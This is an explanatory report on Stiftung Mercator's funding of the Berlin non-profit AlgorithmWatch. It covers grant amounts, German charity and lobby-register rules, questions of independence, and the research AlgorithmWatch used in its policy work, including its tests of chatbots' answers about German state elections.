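# Stiftung Mercator's funding of AlgorithmWatch and its work on the EU AI Act

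## Who are Stiftung Mercator and AlgorithmWatch, and why did one fund the other?

Stiftung Mercator is a private charitable foundation in Essen, Germany. AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit organisation in Berlin that studies how companies and public authorities use software to make decisions about people, and campaigns for rules on this use. In January 2022, AlgorithmWatch announced that the foundation would support its policy and advocacy work for three years. Advocacy includes position papers, campaigns and meetings with lawmakers, all meant to change laws or policy. The EU institutions were then negotiating the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The foundation has since approved a second grant.

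### The foundation

The Karl Schmidt family, merchants and entrepreneurs from Duisburg, set up Stiftung Mercator in 1996 and named it after the cartographer Gerhard Mercator, who had lived in their city for decades. Its money comes from the family fortune. According to the foundation's account of its finances, the Schmidts endowed it directly and put further assets into a second charity, the Meridian Stiftung, which owns Stiftung Mercator outright and regularly donates to it.

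Stiftung Mercator reports in its annual review that it supported 80 new projects with about 61.3 million euros in 2025, bringing its total since 1996 to 2,240 projects. It works in four fields: social participation and cohesion, climate, Europe's role in the world, and digital society. About four in five projects belong to outside organisations. The foundation does not make open-ended funding commitments.

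The digital programme began in autumn 2020. By April 2024 it had funded 44 projects worth 34 million euros under its head, Carla Hustedt. She had earlier run a project on the ethics of algorithms at another foundation, the Bertelsmann Stiftung. Stiftung Mercator's *Digital Society* lists the programme's aims as adapting the basic norms of social life to the spread of algorithmic systems, defending democracy against the harmful effects of digitisation, and making people more able and willing to join public debate.

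### AlgorithmWatch and its subject

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make, prepare or steer decisions about people. For example, a bank can use a program to compare a loan applicant's answers and payment history with the records of earlier borrowers and calculate a score. If the score falls below the bank's threshold, the bank refuses the loan. A clerk may still sign the letter but has little left to decide, and the applicant may never learn which detail lowered the score.

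The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *Algorithm Watch (AlgorithmWatch)* lists Lorena Jaume-Palasí, Lorenz Matzat, Matthias Spielkamp and Katharina Anna Zweig as founders. The organisation has existed since 2017 as a gGmbH, a limited company that must use its money for charitable purposes. Spielkamp, a journalist and the executive director, is the only founder among the current owners. He holds half the shares, and Christina Elmer and Angela Müller hold a quarter each. A three-member supervisory board, which includes the former federal minister Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, oversees the management.

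In December 2017 AlgorithmWatch (2017) announced grants from the Bertelsmann Stiftung and the trade-union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, which together came to a "mid-six-digit sum". In 2025 it had an income of about 2.01 million euros and an average of 27 employees, up from 21.5 the year before, according to its *financial statement as at 31.12.2025* (2026). Grants made up 96 percent of that income, and donations, at about 35,000 euros, less than 2 percent.

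Journalists, researchers and policy staff work side by side, and AlgorithmWatch's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) gives a fair idea of the mix:

- The journalism team paid eight reporters from seven countries a stipend of 7,200 euros each to investigate algorithms, and ran a newsletter with 8,300 subscribers.
- Researchers put 817 questions about three German state elections to language models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and collected almost 600,000 answers, many of them inaccurate. In late August 2024 Microsoft began to block most such questions in its chatbot Copilot, a change for which AlgorithmWatch credits its own pressure.
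- Policy staff testified before the digital committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, in favour of a complete ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces, meaning the recognition of people at a distance by their face, gait or other bodily features.

A separate communications and campaigns team, new that year, carries the results to a wider public.

### The case for the grant

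In its January 2022 announcement, *From evidence to impact*, AlgorithmWatch compared digital rights groups with the environmental movement. It wrote that groups such as WWF, Greenpeace and the German associations NABU and BUND had shown how much civil society can achieve, but that each probably had more money than all political initiatives for digital rights in Germany combined. Digital rights groups therefore had far less influence than the subject deserved. More money would let them work on a larger scale and become better known, and only a better-known organisation could achieve lasting financial stability. Mercator's support would pay for policy and advocacy work and so help to "build and consolidate a sustainable organization".

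The announcement gives no budget figures to support its comparison, but the general direction is hard to doubt. The last step of the argument is weaker, because although publicity has brought paying supporters to the big environmental associations, the donations in the 2025 accounts are tiny and AlgorithmWatch still depends on foundations and public grants.

AlgorithmWatch's accounts make it clearer what "sustainable" means in practice. Most funders give project funding, a grant tied to a defined piece of work. Martina Schmidt-Wirtschaftsprüfung's *Bericht über die freiwillige Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31.12.2025* (2026), the full auditors' report, explains that staff posts therefore depend on particular projects and on how long their money lasts. In 2025 AlgorithmWatch raised substantial sums for building and running the organisation itself, which let it finance staff for longer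 and pay for the administration that every project needs. Such core funding matters a good deal to a policy team because lawmakers take years over a law, and the people who follow it have to stay employed between projects.

In the announcement, AlgorithmWatch promised detailed proposals for national, European and international lawmakers, legal advice for people affected by automated decision-making, tools for testing systems and guidance for public administrations. It did not name the AI Act, though work on the Act fell within this broad description.

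Mercator's stated reasons also indicate that it was supporting AlgorithmWatch and its way of working as a whole, rather than targeting a particular clause of a law. The foundation calls the institutional strengthening of civil society groups an important instrument of its digital strategy, meant to help them take part in debates on regulation more knowledgeably and effectively. In describing the second grant, which it approved in 2025, the foundation praises AlgorithmWatch as a "critical-constructive watchdog" with an outstanding reputation in politics and civil society. It says institutional funding should give AlgorithmWatch a resilient structure and room to organise itself around its revised theory of change, its account of how its work leads to results.

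### The funder's view of the field

Mercator set out its wider thinking in April 2024 in *Die Digitalpolitische Zivilgesellschaft*, a study of the German groups that try to shape digital policy. The study came out more than two years after AlgorithmWatch announced the first grant, so it cannot have been the basis for that grant, but it could have informed the second, since Hustedt presents it in the preface as a foundation for future funding decisions.

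The consultant Simon Höher wrote the study with Peter Bihr, a special adviser to Mercator's digital programme, and Hustedt edited it. Höher and Bihr combined desk research with open interviews with eleven experts, who chose which topics mattered. Some of the experts worked in the field, including people from the civil liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), Wikimedia Deutschland and HateAid, which supports victims of online abuse. Others had an overview of the field or came from neighbouring ones such as climate philanthropy. The study also draws on an internal Mercator survey with many more interviews. Höher and Bihr plan a comparable study in about five years.

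In this paper, a funder describes a field it pays for, drawing largely on conversations with people who work in it. The eleven interviewees include no serving politicians and nobody from AlgorithmWatch. The paper still holds up AlgorithmWatch as an example of a group that combines policy analysis, advocacy and investigative research. It also praises F5, an alliance of AlgorithmWatch, GFF, Wikimedia Deutschland, Reporters Without Borders and the Open Knowledge Foundation, as a rare case of close cooperation.

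Their main finding is that the field is maturing. More kinds of organisation take part, their roles are more distinct, and they form alliances more readily. But interviewees said the field lacks a shared vision of where digital society should go, and no youth movement comparable to Fridays for Future has appeared. Many groups know their subject thoroughly but understand political procedure poorly, so officials find their recommendations harder to use than those of company lobbyists, who know when and where to intervene. Politicians often lack knowledge more than will. The study contrasts this with climate policy.

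Some of the study's figures are relevant to AlgorithmWatch's comparison with the environmental movement. In 2021, seven international foundations, all among the leading funders of digital rights in Europe, gave 390 million US dollars for climate work and 126 million for data and digital rights, a ratio of about three to one. The gap is probably wider across philanthropy as a whole, because these seven are unusually interested in digital rights. The figures cover only foundation grants, not the membership fees and public donations that sustain a group like Greenpeace. In 2021 and 2022, Germany received more digital rights funding than any country except the United States and Britain, although the money came from few funders. Only 14 percent of grants were meant for public campaigns, outreach and work on public narratives.

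Meanwhile, the EU lobbying budgets of Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft had grown tenfold on average within a decade. In the 2022 announcement, AlgorithmWatch had treated money as the main bottleneck. Höher and Bihr disagree in their study. They think civil society will never match the companies' resources and doesn't need to, because it has more political legitimacy, and they put their hopes in cleverer advocacy and better coordination. The two positions are compatible, since coordination also takes paid staff, but Höher and Bihr's view leads to funding a network rather than a single strong organisation.

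The study's recommendations to funders follow the second line. It advises foundations to favour coalitions and portfolios of groups, invest in communication and political skills, and change how they judge results. It welcomes a gradual shift from project to core funding but objects that core funding, too, centres on individual organisations. By that standard, the AlgorithmWatch grants follow only half of the study's advice.

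According to the study, funders like to fix indicators in advance and count workshops, talks or publications, but policy work seldom follows a predictable path. Interviewees thought that confidential conversations between experts and policymakers were particularly effective, though hardly any quantitative report would show them. Reporting can also take up entire staff positions. The study therefore recommends setting clear criteria at the outset and holding open-ended reviews afterwards, repeated if necessary, of what changed for the people the grant was meant to help. This is sensible advice, but a funder and its partner can easily find the influence they hoped for when they look back, and private conversations are hard for outsiders to check.

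### What charity law allows

Both organisations are charities, and German law requires charities to spend their money on the charitable purposes listed in section 52 of the tax code. The list does not include political campaigning as such. AlgorithmWatch pursues four of the listed purposes, according to Martina Schmidt-Wirtschaftsprüfung: research, education, development cooperation, and consumer advice and protection. A foundation such as Mercator may give money to another charity for purposes of this kind. AlgorithmWatch may then use the money to influence legislation if this serves one of its purposes, but not to support a political party. For instance, demanding that people be able to challenge an automated refusal of credit fits consumer protection well.

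It is hard to say how much politics a charity can engage in before politics becomes its purpose rather than a means to it. In 2019 the Federal Fiscal Court, Germany's highest tax court, ruled against the anti-globalisation network Attac, which had relied on political education as its charitable purpose. The Allianz "Rechtssicherheit für politische Willensbildung" (2021), roughly "alliance for legal certainty in political opinion-forming", argues that since then groups that campaign for human rights or social justice can no longer rely on that purpose. The alliance had 239 member organisations in June 2026. Its *Sofort-Forderungen zur Änderung der Abgabenordnung* (2019) called on lawmakers to add human rights, fundamental rights and informational self-determination (a person's control over their own data) to the list of charitable purposes.

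Lawmakers have not done so, but the tax authorities have relaxed their position somewhat. Guidance from January 2022 lets charities speak out occasionally on matters outside their stated purposes and treats political activity as a legitimate means to a charitable end. In an evaluation of the alliance's work, Socius (2024) counts these changes as successes but notes that the larger reform has not happened. The guidance binds tax offices but not courts, so a charity that relies on it still takes some risk.

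AlgorithmWatch belongs to the alliance, according to its entry *AW AlgorithmWatch gGmbH* (2026) in the lobby register, the German parliament's public register of those who seek to influence it or the federal government. However, AlgorithmWatch's own *Transparency & Governance reporting* states that it is a member of no other organisation. AlgorithmWatch has an interest in the alliance's work because much of its own work concerns fundamental rights, which are not a separate item on the list. If it lost its charitable status, it would lose its tax exemption and access to most foundation money, and foundations provide most of its income. The tax office has raised no objection so far, and its latest certificate, of March 2026, confirms the exemption until the end of 2029. For 2025 AlgorithmWatch declared between 30,001 and 40,000 euros for direct lobbying, at most 2 percent of its spending, and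 about half a full-time post. The register covers only contacts with the federal level, and that sum excludes most of what counts as advocacy in the wider sense.

The legal question has recently become political. In May 2026, the alliance's newsletter *Allianzen #4* (2026) discussed a demand by the far-right party AfD for a parliamentary inquiry into the funding of associations. Mercator's directors write in their review of 2025 that the foundation's partners in Germany face growing pressure to justify their work and secure funding for it.

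## How much did Mercator give, and for how long?

Stiftung Mercator committed 1,200,982.47 euros to AlgorithmWatch for the four and a half years from January 2022 to June 2026. AlgorithmWatch announced this first grant in January 2022. Mercator approved a second grant in 2025, but its amount and length do not appear in AlgorithmWatch's accounts or in the lobby register, so the total for both grants is unknown.

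The figure for the first grant comes from a list of funding commitments that AlgorithmWatch supplied as an annex to Martina Schmidt-Wirtschaftsprüfung's *Bericht über die freiwillige Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31.12.2024* (2025). The auditors did not check the list, but at least one other item on it matches the funder's published figure. AlgorithmWatch lists 645,000 euros over three years from the Schöpflin Stiftung, another German foundation, whose web page *AlgorithmWatch* lists its support as 215,000 euros a year.

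### From three years to four and a half

AlgorithmWatch announced a three-year grant without stating the amount. The later list shows the same grant under the German title "Von Wissen zu Wirkung" (from knowledge to impact), with a term eighteen months longer.

A column headed "Balance 31.12.24" shows 469,503.90 euros for Mercator. AlgorithmWatch does not define the term, but it most likely means the part of each grant that it had not yet spent. For example, a grant of 104,000 euros from the Robert Bosch Stiftung began on 1 December 2024 and had a balance of 103,750 euros at the end of that month. AlgorithmWatch could easily have spent 250 euros in the first few weeks, but a foundation is unlikely to transfer so little as a first instalment.

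On this reading, AlgorithmWatch had used 731,479 euros of Mercator's money, or 61 percent of the total, by the end of the three announced years. Perhaps the work went more slowly than planned and Mercator let AlgorithmWatch spend the rest later, or perhaps Mercator added both time and money. The original sum would show which happened, but the list gives only the current one. The auditors issued their report in October 2025, so the longer period could be connected with the foundation's decision that year.

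### Year by year

AlgorithmWatch has to declare its large funders in the lobby register, with amounts given in bands of 10,000 euros. Its register entries declared 310,001 to 320,000 euros from Mercator for 2024 (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags AW AlgorithmWatch gGmbH*, 2025) and 230,001 to 240,000 euros for 2025 (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags AW AlgorithmWatch gGmbH*, 2026).

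These figures probably show how much of Mercator's money AlgorithmWatch used each year, rather than how much Mercator transferred. AlgorithmWatch's accounts record grant money that it has received but not yet spent as a debt to the funder, and the total it registered for 2025 matches the income line for grants. Schöpflin's contributions also support this reading. The foundation gives 215,000 euros a year, but AlgorithmWatch declared 270,001 to 280,000 euros from it for 2025, the last year of that grant. The unspent balance at the start of the year was 278,992 euros. The drop of about a quarter in Mercator's figure may therefore reflect only the pace of the work, not a cut in support.

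If AlgorithmWatch had used 731,479 euros by the end of 2024, including 310,001 to 320,000 euros in 2024 itself, then it used between 411,000 and 422,000 euros in 2022 and 2023 combined, an average of a little over 200,000 a year. The amounts for those two years can't be worked out separately. If all the Mercator money AlgorithmWatch used in 2025 came from the first grant, some 230,000 to 240,000 euros of that grant would have remained for the first half of 2026, about as much as it used in the whole of 2025.

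The table sets Mercator beside the other large funders. The commitments are those on AlgorithmWatch's list, and the annual amounts come from the register.

| Funder | Commitment (euros) | Period | 2024 (euros) | 2025 (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiftung Mercator | 1,200,982 | Jan 2022 to June 2026 | 310,001–320,000 | 230,001–240,000 |
| Alfred Landecker Foundation | 1,499,288 | Dec 2022 to Dec 2026 | 320,001–330,000 | 270,001–280,000 |
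| Schöpflin Stiftung | 645,000 | Jan 2023 to Dec 2025 | 230,001–240,000 | 270,001–280,000 |
| Deutsche Postcode Lotterie | 250,000 | Sept 2024 to Aug 2026 | 200,001–210,000 | below the threshold |
| Federal family ministry | 424,896 | Jan to Dec 2025 | none | 420,001–430,000 |

The listed grant from the Postcode Lotterie, a charity lottery, began only in September 2024, so part of the lottery's amount for that year probably belongs to an earlier grant.

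### Mercator's share of the income

AlgorithmWatch registered gifts of 1,880,001 to 1,890,000 euros for 2024 and 1,920,001 to 1,930,000 euros for 2025. Taking the middle of each band gives these shares for Mercator, which the width of the bands can shift by less than half a percentage point:

- **2024:** 315,000 ÷ 1,885,000 = 16.7 percent
- **2025:** 235,000 ÷ 1,925,000 = 12.2 percent
- **2025 without the ministry's grant:** 235,000 ÷ (1,928,193 − 425,000) = 15.6 percent

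The last line is necessary because the registered "gifts" for 2025 almost certainly include public money. Under the register's separate heading for public grants, AlgorithmWatch declared 420,001 to 430,000 euros from the family ministry for its part in a joint project on digital democracy. If this came on top of the registered gifts, the total would exceed 2.3 million euros, but AlgorithmWatch's total income in 2025 was only 2,010,861 euros. The grants line in its accounts, 1,928,193 euros, falls within the band for registered gifts, and all other income comes to about 83,000 euros, too little to include the ministry's money. The note to the accounts that attributes the whole grants line to foundations and other non-profit organisations must therefore be imprecise.

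Excluding the ministry's grant, Mercator's share fell by only about one percentage point between the two years, because its contribution and other private funding both shrank. Private gifts fell by about a fifth, from 1.89 to 1.50 million euros, and the ministry's grant made up the difference for a year.

The split between public and private money in 2025 is not quite certain. AlgorithmWatch's list also includes a grant of 249,781 euros from the environment ministry, for January 2025 to June 2026, to study whether a non-profit credit-scoring service is feasible. The register entry for 2025 does not show it. The project may have started late, or the entry may be incomplete. If AlgorithmWatch used some of this money in 2025, Mercator's share of the private funding was higher than 15.6 percent.

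Mercator provided 15.3 percent of AlgorithmWatch's total income, including fees and donations, in 2024 and 11.7 percent in 2025. The German accounts are the better source for repeating the 2024 calculation because only the German text is authoritative. The English version, AlgorithmWatch's *financial statement as at 31.12.2024* (2025), lists as donations about 232,000 euros that the German original lists as grants. The sum of the two lines is the same, but Mercator's share of grants would appear to be 20 percent on the English figures, compared with 17.5 percent on the German ones.

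The registered total for 2024 is also slightly lower than the 1,896,299 euros of grants and donations in the accounts. AlgorithmWatch updated its entry in August 2025, two months before the auditors finished, so it probably used provisional figures.

### What the lobby register leaves out

Mercator's grant began on 1 January 2022, but AlgorithmWatch declared that it had received no gifts above 20,000 euros that year, according to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags AW AlgorithmWatch gGmbH* (2023).

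The wording of the form probably explains this. The 2023 version used the term "Schenkungen Dritter" (gifts from third parties). In ordinary legal German a *Schenkung* is a present, so an organisation could reasonably decide that money tied to an agreed programme of work doesn't count. The later versions use "gifts and other lifetime contributions", which plainly covers foundation grants. The 2022 entry also omits Schöpflin, another foundation, which had supported AlgorithmWatch since 2019. It does list two federal ministries, with 170,001 to 180,000 and 190,001 to 200,000 euros, because public grants already had their own heading. It therefore looks as if AlgorithmWatch left out foundation grants as a class, and there is no sign that it was trying to conceal Mercator's support, which it had publicly announced.

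The newer form also has gaps. AlgorithmWatch must name a donor only if the contribution is above 10,000 euros and makes up more than a tenth of all gifts. In 2025 that threshold was roughly 193,000 euros, and Mercator's contribution exceeded it by only about 40,000. Smaller donors are not listed, so the Postcode Lotterie's absence in 2025 does not mean it had stopped paying. The entries describe Mercator's contribution only as "Fördermittel" (funding), without a purpose or period.

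The declared cost of lobbying is even less informative about the grant. It was in the 30,001 to 40,000 euro band in both 2024 and 2025, which is at most 13 percent of Mercator's contribution in 2024. It covers only federal lobbying, so it excludes a meeting with a member of the European Parliament about the AI Act. The figures also do not show which funder paid for the lobbying.

Comparisons over time are also risky because the old form required a head count of lobbying staff, while the new one requires full-time equivalents. For 2022, AlgorithmWatch declared 11 to 20 employees in lobbying and costs of no more than 10,000 euros. The change in counting explains how the staff figure could later fall to half a post while the declared cost at least tripled.

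### How large is the grant by comparison?

Among the twelve commitments on AlgorithmWatch's list, only Landecker's is larger than Mercator's. Spread evenly over its full period, Mercator's grant comes to about 267,000 euros a year, compared with 367,000 from Landecker and 215,000 from Schöpflin. Mercator's grant was for policy and advocacy work in general, while Landecker's money has a narrower purpose. It pays for examining algorithms and their effects on society, for example on social media, according to the Alfred Landecker Foundation's *Auditing Algorithms for Systemic Risks*.

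The grant was above average for Mercator but not exceptional. Stiftung Mercator (2022) reported pledging about 51.2 million euros to 78 new projects in 2021, or about 656,000 euros per project. AlgorithmWatch's grant is nearly twice that, though it covers a long period and may include a later addition.

The foundation gave considerably more to a university research project on AI. According to a University of Bonn press release on the science news service idw, the five-year project at the universities of Bonn and Cambridge was to begin in April 2022 with a core team of seventeen researchers. Mercator gave it 3.8 million euros, more than three times its grant to AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation of more than twenty people. At 760,000 euros a year, the project also received nearly three times as much annually. Two grants are too few to show whether Mercator prefers research to advocacy.

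The 1.2 million euros for Berlin does not include a grant that AlgorithmWatch CH, the Swiss sister organisation, receives from Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, a different foundation. AlgorithmWatch CH's *Jahresbericht 2022* (2023) records that the organisation secured this grant at the end of 2022, to follow start-up funding from the Migros Pionierfonds. The grant runs for three years and supports advocacy and organisational development. According to AlgorithmWatch CH, one of its aims is to diversify the organisation's funding.

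### Could funders shape what AlgorithmWatch says?

When a group campaigns for laws with money from a few foundations, people may suspect that it campaigns for what those foundations want. Foundations could have this influence without giving orders. Staff might avoid a position that could endanger the next grant, or drift towards subjects that have funding available.

AlgorithmWatch depends on a small number of funders. Landecker, Mercator and Schöpflin together provided about 46 percent of registered gifts in 2024. In 2025 they provided about 41 percent, or 52 percent excluding the ministry's grant. Mercator's 2025 contribution would have paid for between four and five employees at AlgorithmWatch's average staff cost of roughly 50,600 euros. Losing that contribution would harm the organisation but would not close it.

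AlgorithmWatch's reserves give it some room to say no to a funder. A surplus of 341,000 euros in 2024 more than doubled them, and at the end of 2025 they stood at 604,000 euros, enough to replace Mercator's contribution for two and a half years. But they would cover only about three and a half months of total spending, so they offer little protection if several funders leave at once. This is a real possibility, because the listed grants from the four largest funders of 2025 all end between December 2025 and December 2026. Unspent grant money also fell from 737,000 to 384,000 euros during 2025. Pressure to please a funder is likely to be strongest when renewals are due.

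Small donations would be an alternative, since no single donor could threaten to withdraw much money. AlgorithmWatch has run professional fundraising since 2024, but its donations fell from about 92,000 euros that year to 35,000 in 2025.

The formal safeguards mostly concern ownership and openness. No funder holds shares in AlgorithmWatch, which declares in the register that it lobbies only in its own interest and that nobody commissions its lobbying. Its *Transparency & Governance reporting*, which follows a voluntary standard from Transparency International Germany, names every funder that provides more than a tenth of its budget. For 2025 these are Landecker, Mercator, Schöpflin and the family ministry, so outsiders can at least compare AlgorithmWatch's positions with its main funders.

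The supervisory board is a limited check on the management. Its three unpaid members can inspect all the company's records and demand any information from the management. Martina Schmidt-Wirtschaftsprüfung lists their main decisions, which concern the annual accounts, the budget and formal approval of the management's conduct, but not whether to accept a particular grant. The shareholders appoint and dismiss the board, and Matthias Spielkamp, the managing director it supervises, owns half the shares. This arrangement keeps funders out of the company's formal decisions, but it would do little to stop a management that became too cautious about offending them.

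The federal family ministry has a more obvious stake than Mercator in what AlgorithmWatch says. In 2025 it provided 22 percent of AlgorithmWatch's grants, nearly twice Mercator's share, while AlgorithmWatch was lobbying the federal government. Among other things, AlgorithmWatch opposed plans to give the federal police new biometric surveillance powers. A different ministry is responsible for the police, but AlgorithmWatch evidently felt free to object while it had the money. This is better evidence of independence than any declaration, though one case cannot rule out restraint on other subjects.

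A similar test is difficult with Mercator because the foundation and AlgorithmWatch agreed on so much from the start. A foundation that wants a stronger civil society in digital policy will choose a group that already campaigns for rules on algorithms. If the two still agree three years later, the reason may be that Mercator chose well. There would be stronger evidence of the foundation's influence if AlgorithmWatch changed a position soon after a grant, or kept quiet on an issue where it disagreed with the foundation. The accounts and register entries contain no evidence of either, but such documents would not be expected to.

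The audits also cannot establish what the grant achieved. Martina Schmidt-Wirtschaftsprüfung gave the accounts for 2024 and 2025 a clean opinion, but its mandate expressly excluded checking whether AlgorithmWatch had spent each project's money properly. An evaluation would have to look beyond spending and examine what the policy work changed. Höher and Bihr recommend this kind of review to foundations in their study for Mercator.

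## Which research did the policy work draw on, and who paid for it?

AlgorithmWatch's policy staff relied mostly on research that funders other than Stiftung Mercator had paid for. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, two federal ministries, the Alfred Landecker Foundation and the Robert Bosch Stiftung each funded a large project. The published descriptions of these projects do not list the Essen-based Stiftung Mercator as a funder. One study acknowledges support from Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, a separate Swiss foundation.

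AlgorithmWatch did not name any studies when it announced the Mercator grant. Much of the evidence already existed, since three of the five projects had begun before January 2022.

### The main projects

**Automating Society** surveyed which automated decision-making (ADM) systems authorities and companies in Europe used, for what purposes and under what rules. Researchers and journalists collected cases country by country, and the second edition, in 2020, covered sixteen countries. They found ADM in many public services, often with no public record of it, and AlgorithmWatch called for public registers. It published the report with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, which had given it a grant in 2017. AlgorithmWatch said it would use that money to find out which systems were in use and explain them to non-experts.

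The Hans Böckler Foundation's grant of the same year paid for research on software that evaluates employees or makes predictions about them, such as who is likely to resign. AlgorithmWatch asked what these systems offer employers, how much employees know about them, and how much say employees have in how the systems are used. AlgorithmWatch's *Projects* lists publications from early 2020 that include a guide to help works councils check AI systems and a paper on what lawmakers should do.

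**DataSkop** began in September 2020. Because outsiders can't see what a platform shows its users, AlgorithmWatch built a website where people could donate their own data for analysis. This research tool was the project's main result. The federal research ministry gave AlgorithmWatch between 170,001 and 180,000 euros in 2022 for DataSkop and for a network linking it with nine similar projects, according to the lobby register entry (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2023).

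**SustAIn**, from 2021, was a project on how to judge the sustainability of an AI system in practice, including its environmental impact. AlgorithmWatch developed criteria and indicators, along with tools that organisations could use to report on their own systems. The environment ministry contributed 190,001 to 200,000 euros in 2022. Together, the two ministries gave at least 360,000 euros that year, probably more than AlgorithmWatch used of Mercator's grant. The project's policy paper appeared in March 2024, too late to influence the main bargaining over the AI Act, because negotiators had already settled its content.

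**Auditing Algorithms for Systemic Risks**, the Landecker project, started in December 2022. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are dangers that a large service poses to society as a whole, for example to elections. AlgorithmWatch set out to develop ways for outsiders to check algorithms for these risks, and to test the methods on real services. In related work in 2024, it found severe problems with Meta's dashboard for the European Parliament election and reported them to the European Commission. It also wrote position papers on how regulators should involve experts and gather evidence of risks.

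**Automation on the Move** examined the use of AI and automated decision-making on migrants, refugees and travellers. AlgorithmWatch wanted to find out who uses such systems, why, and which safeguards are missing. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, which paid for the project, says it combined investigative journalism, desk research, fieldwork and conversations with affected people, and led to policy recommendations. In its border research, AlgorithmWatch documented how public money funds digital surveillance technology. The German satirical television show *ZDF Magazin Royale* presented the findings to millions of people in 2024.

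The EU paid for some research through its Horizon Europe programme, under which AlgorithmWatch and its partners in the FINDHR project developed algorithms, methods and training to reduce discrimination in software that sorts job applications.

### Testing chatbots before elections

AlgorithmWatch first tested a chatbot in 2023, when it and the non-profit AI Forensics asked Microsoft's Bing Chat (later renamed Copilot) about elections in Bavaria, Hesse and Switzerland. *Generative AI and elections* (2023) reports that they prepared 3,515 questions, but Microsoft's checks against automated access limited them to 867. These yielded 5,759 answers, a third of which contained factual errors. The chatbot repeatedly named Volker Bouffier, who had retired from politics, as a leading candidate in Hesse. Microsoft promised improvements, but a second sample a month later showed little change.

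The 2024 study, *Analysing chatbots during the German state elections 2024* (2024), was much larger. It covered Copilot, Google's Gemini and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. With technical help from CASM Technology, AlgorithmWatch proceeded in four steps:

1. It wrote 817 questions on 14 topics, from voting dates to candidates' positions, about the elections in Thuringia and Saxony on 1 September and in Brandenburg on 22 September.
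2. It put these questions to the models automatically and repeatedly between 29 July and 30 September, and collected 598,717 answers.
3. It looked for errors and other problems. Marsh (2024), in *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods*, lists the categories for an early batch of 107,021 answers. They include inaccurate, incomplete, biased and harmful answers, as well as refusals.
4. It told the companies what it had found about the first two elections, then used the Brandenburg election to see whether anything had changed.

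AlgorithmWatch could question Copilot through the ordinary chatbot. It could reach the other models only through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Its summary, *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, gives these error rates:

| Model | How AlgorithmWatch reached it | Inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | API | 45% before the Thuringia and Saxony elections, 60% before Brandenburg |
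| GPT-3.5 | API | about 30% |
| GPT-4o | API | about 14% |
| Copilot | Ordinary chatbot | about 5–10% of the answers it gave |

The table is a poor guide to which chatbot misled the most voters. Gemini had the worst error rate, but its browser version blocked almost all election questions, so ordinary users should rarely have seen those errors. Google made the same point to AlgorithmWatch. The figures for OpenAI's models may also differ from what ChatGPT users saw, because a chatbot can add instructions and settings that the API lacks.

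The models often made up plausible information where they lacked facts, especially about the new party Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht, or merged several people with the same name into one candidate. However, all of them reliably rejected calls for violence against politicians.

These rates describe models that are now more than two years old. In an American test reported in States United's *AI and Elections*, the factual error rate in autumn 2025 was 6.9 percent for Google's AI and 8.2 percent for ChatGPT. Both rates fell to zero in a later round, although many answers were still incomplete. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* that ChatGPT now used US voting information that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with election officials.

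### Why did Copilot begin to block questions?

On 28 August 2024, Microsoft tightened an existing safeguard that made Copilot refuse some election questions. AlgorithmWatch had sent Microsoft its findings, and Microsoft had supplied some usage data at AlgorithmWatch's request. The share of test questions that Copilot blocked rose from about 35 percent in August to about 80 percent.

In AlgorithmWatch's annual report, Matthias Spielkamp writes that Copilot answered nearly all questions about candidates before 28 August and blocked over 80 percent of them afterwards. The study's summary, which is the better source because it is closer to the data, does not support this. It gives a blocking rate of about 80 percent for questions about election procedures, but a lower rate, sometimes only 2 percent, for questions about parties and candidates. By these figures, the safeguard was weakest for the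 questions where an invented scandal could do the most damage to a person.

Spielkamp says of Microsoft, "We forced their hand." The research team's chapter in the same annual report sounds more cooperative and credits better data sharing with the company. AlgorithmWatch very probably contributed to the change, given the timing and its direct contact with Microsoft, but it was not the only source of pressure. Four weeks earlier, AI Forensics' *Chatbots* (2024) had reported that Copilot moderated election questions 50 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Gemini. Microsoft also had duties under the DSA. We can infer little from Google's failure to react, because its chatbot already blocked most such questions.

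The benefit to voters was probably modest. If people asked Copilot 100 questions like those in the study, and 5 to 10 percent of its answers were wrong both before and after the change, blocking 35 questions would leave 65 answers, with three to seven wrong. Blocking 80 would leave 20 answers, with one or two wrong. The stricter safeguard would prevent two to five wrong answers but also remove at least 40 without clear errors. In Microsoft's data, only a few thousand queries were likely to concern each election in the four days around it. AlgorithmWatch would still prefer a refusal that sends people to a reliable source, since users can't tell which answers are wrong.

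### Who paid for the chatbot studies?

According to the 2023 study, the research ministry's DataSkop grant supported data collection and analysis, Stiftung Mercator Schweiz supported the investigation in Switzerland, and the Open Society Foundations paid for part of AI Forensics' work. The Schmidt family founded both Mercator foundations, according to Stiftung Mercator, but the Swiss foundation's support is separate from the grant to AlgorithmWatch in Berlin.

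AlgorithmWatch does not name a funder in its summary of the 2024 study, but the Landecker Foundation is the most likely one. In February 2024, AlgorithmWatch announced that it was continuing its research on Bing and elections, and quoted Oliver Marsh as head of the Landecker-funded auditing project (AlgorithmWatch, 2024). Marsh later led the technical research team and presented the study's first results. The study's subject also fits the Landecker project closely. Landecker may not have covered the whole cost, however.

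If Mercator had paid for the study, AlgorithmWatch would probably have said so, because studies normally acknowledge their funders. *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, a similar chatbot study by Weinmann and Allen for Democracy Reporting International, names the Mercator Foundation as the funder of its project. Mercator is therefore willing to fund research on chatbots, but at AlgorithmWatch it chose to support policy work and the organisation itself.

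### How policy staff carry research into lawmaking

Lawmakers can rarely use a research finding as it stands. Someone has to work out which article of a draft law it concerns, propose different wording before the relevant committee decides, answer questions, and return when the draft changes. Research grants often end with a publication, so funding for policy staff can determine whether officials use a report.

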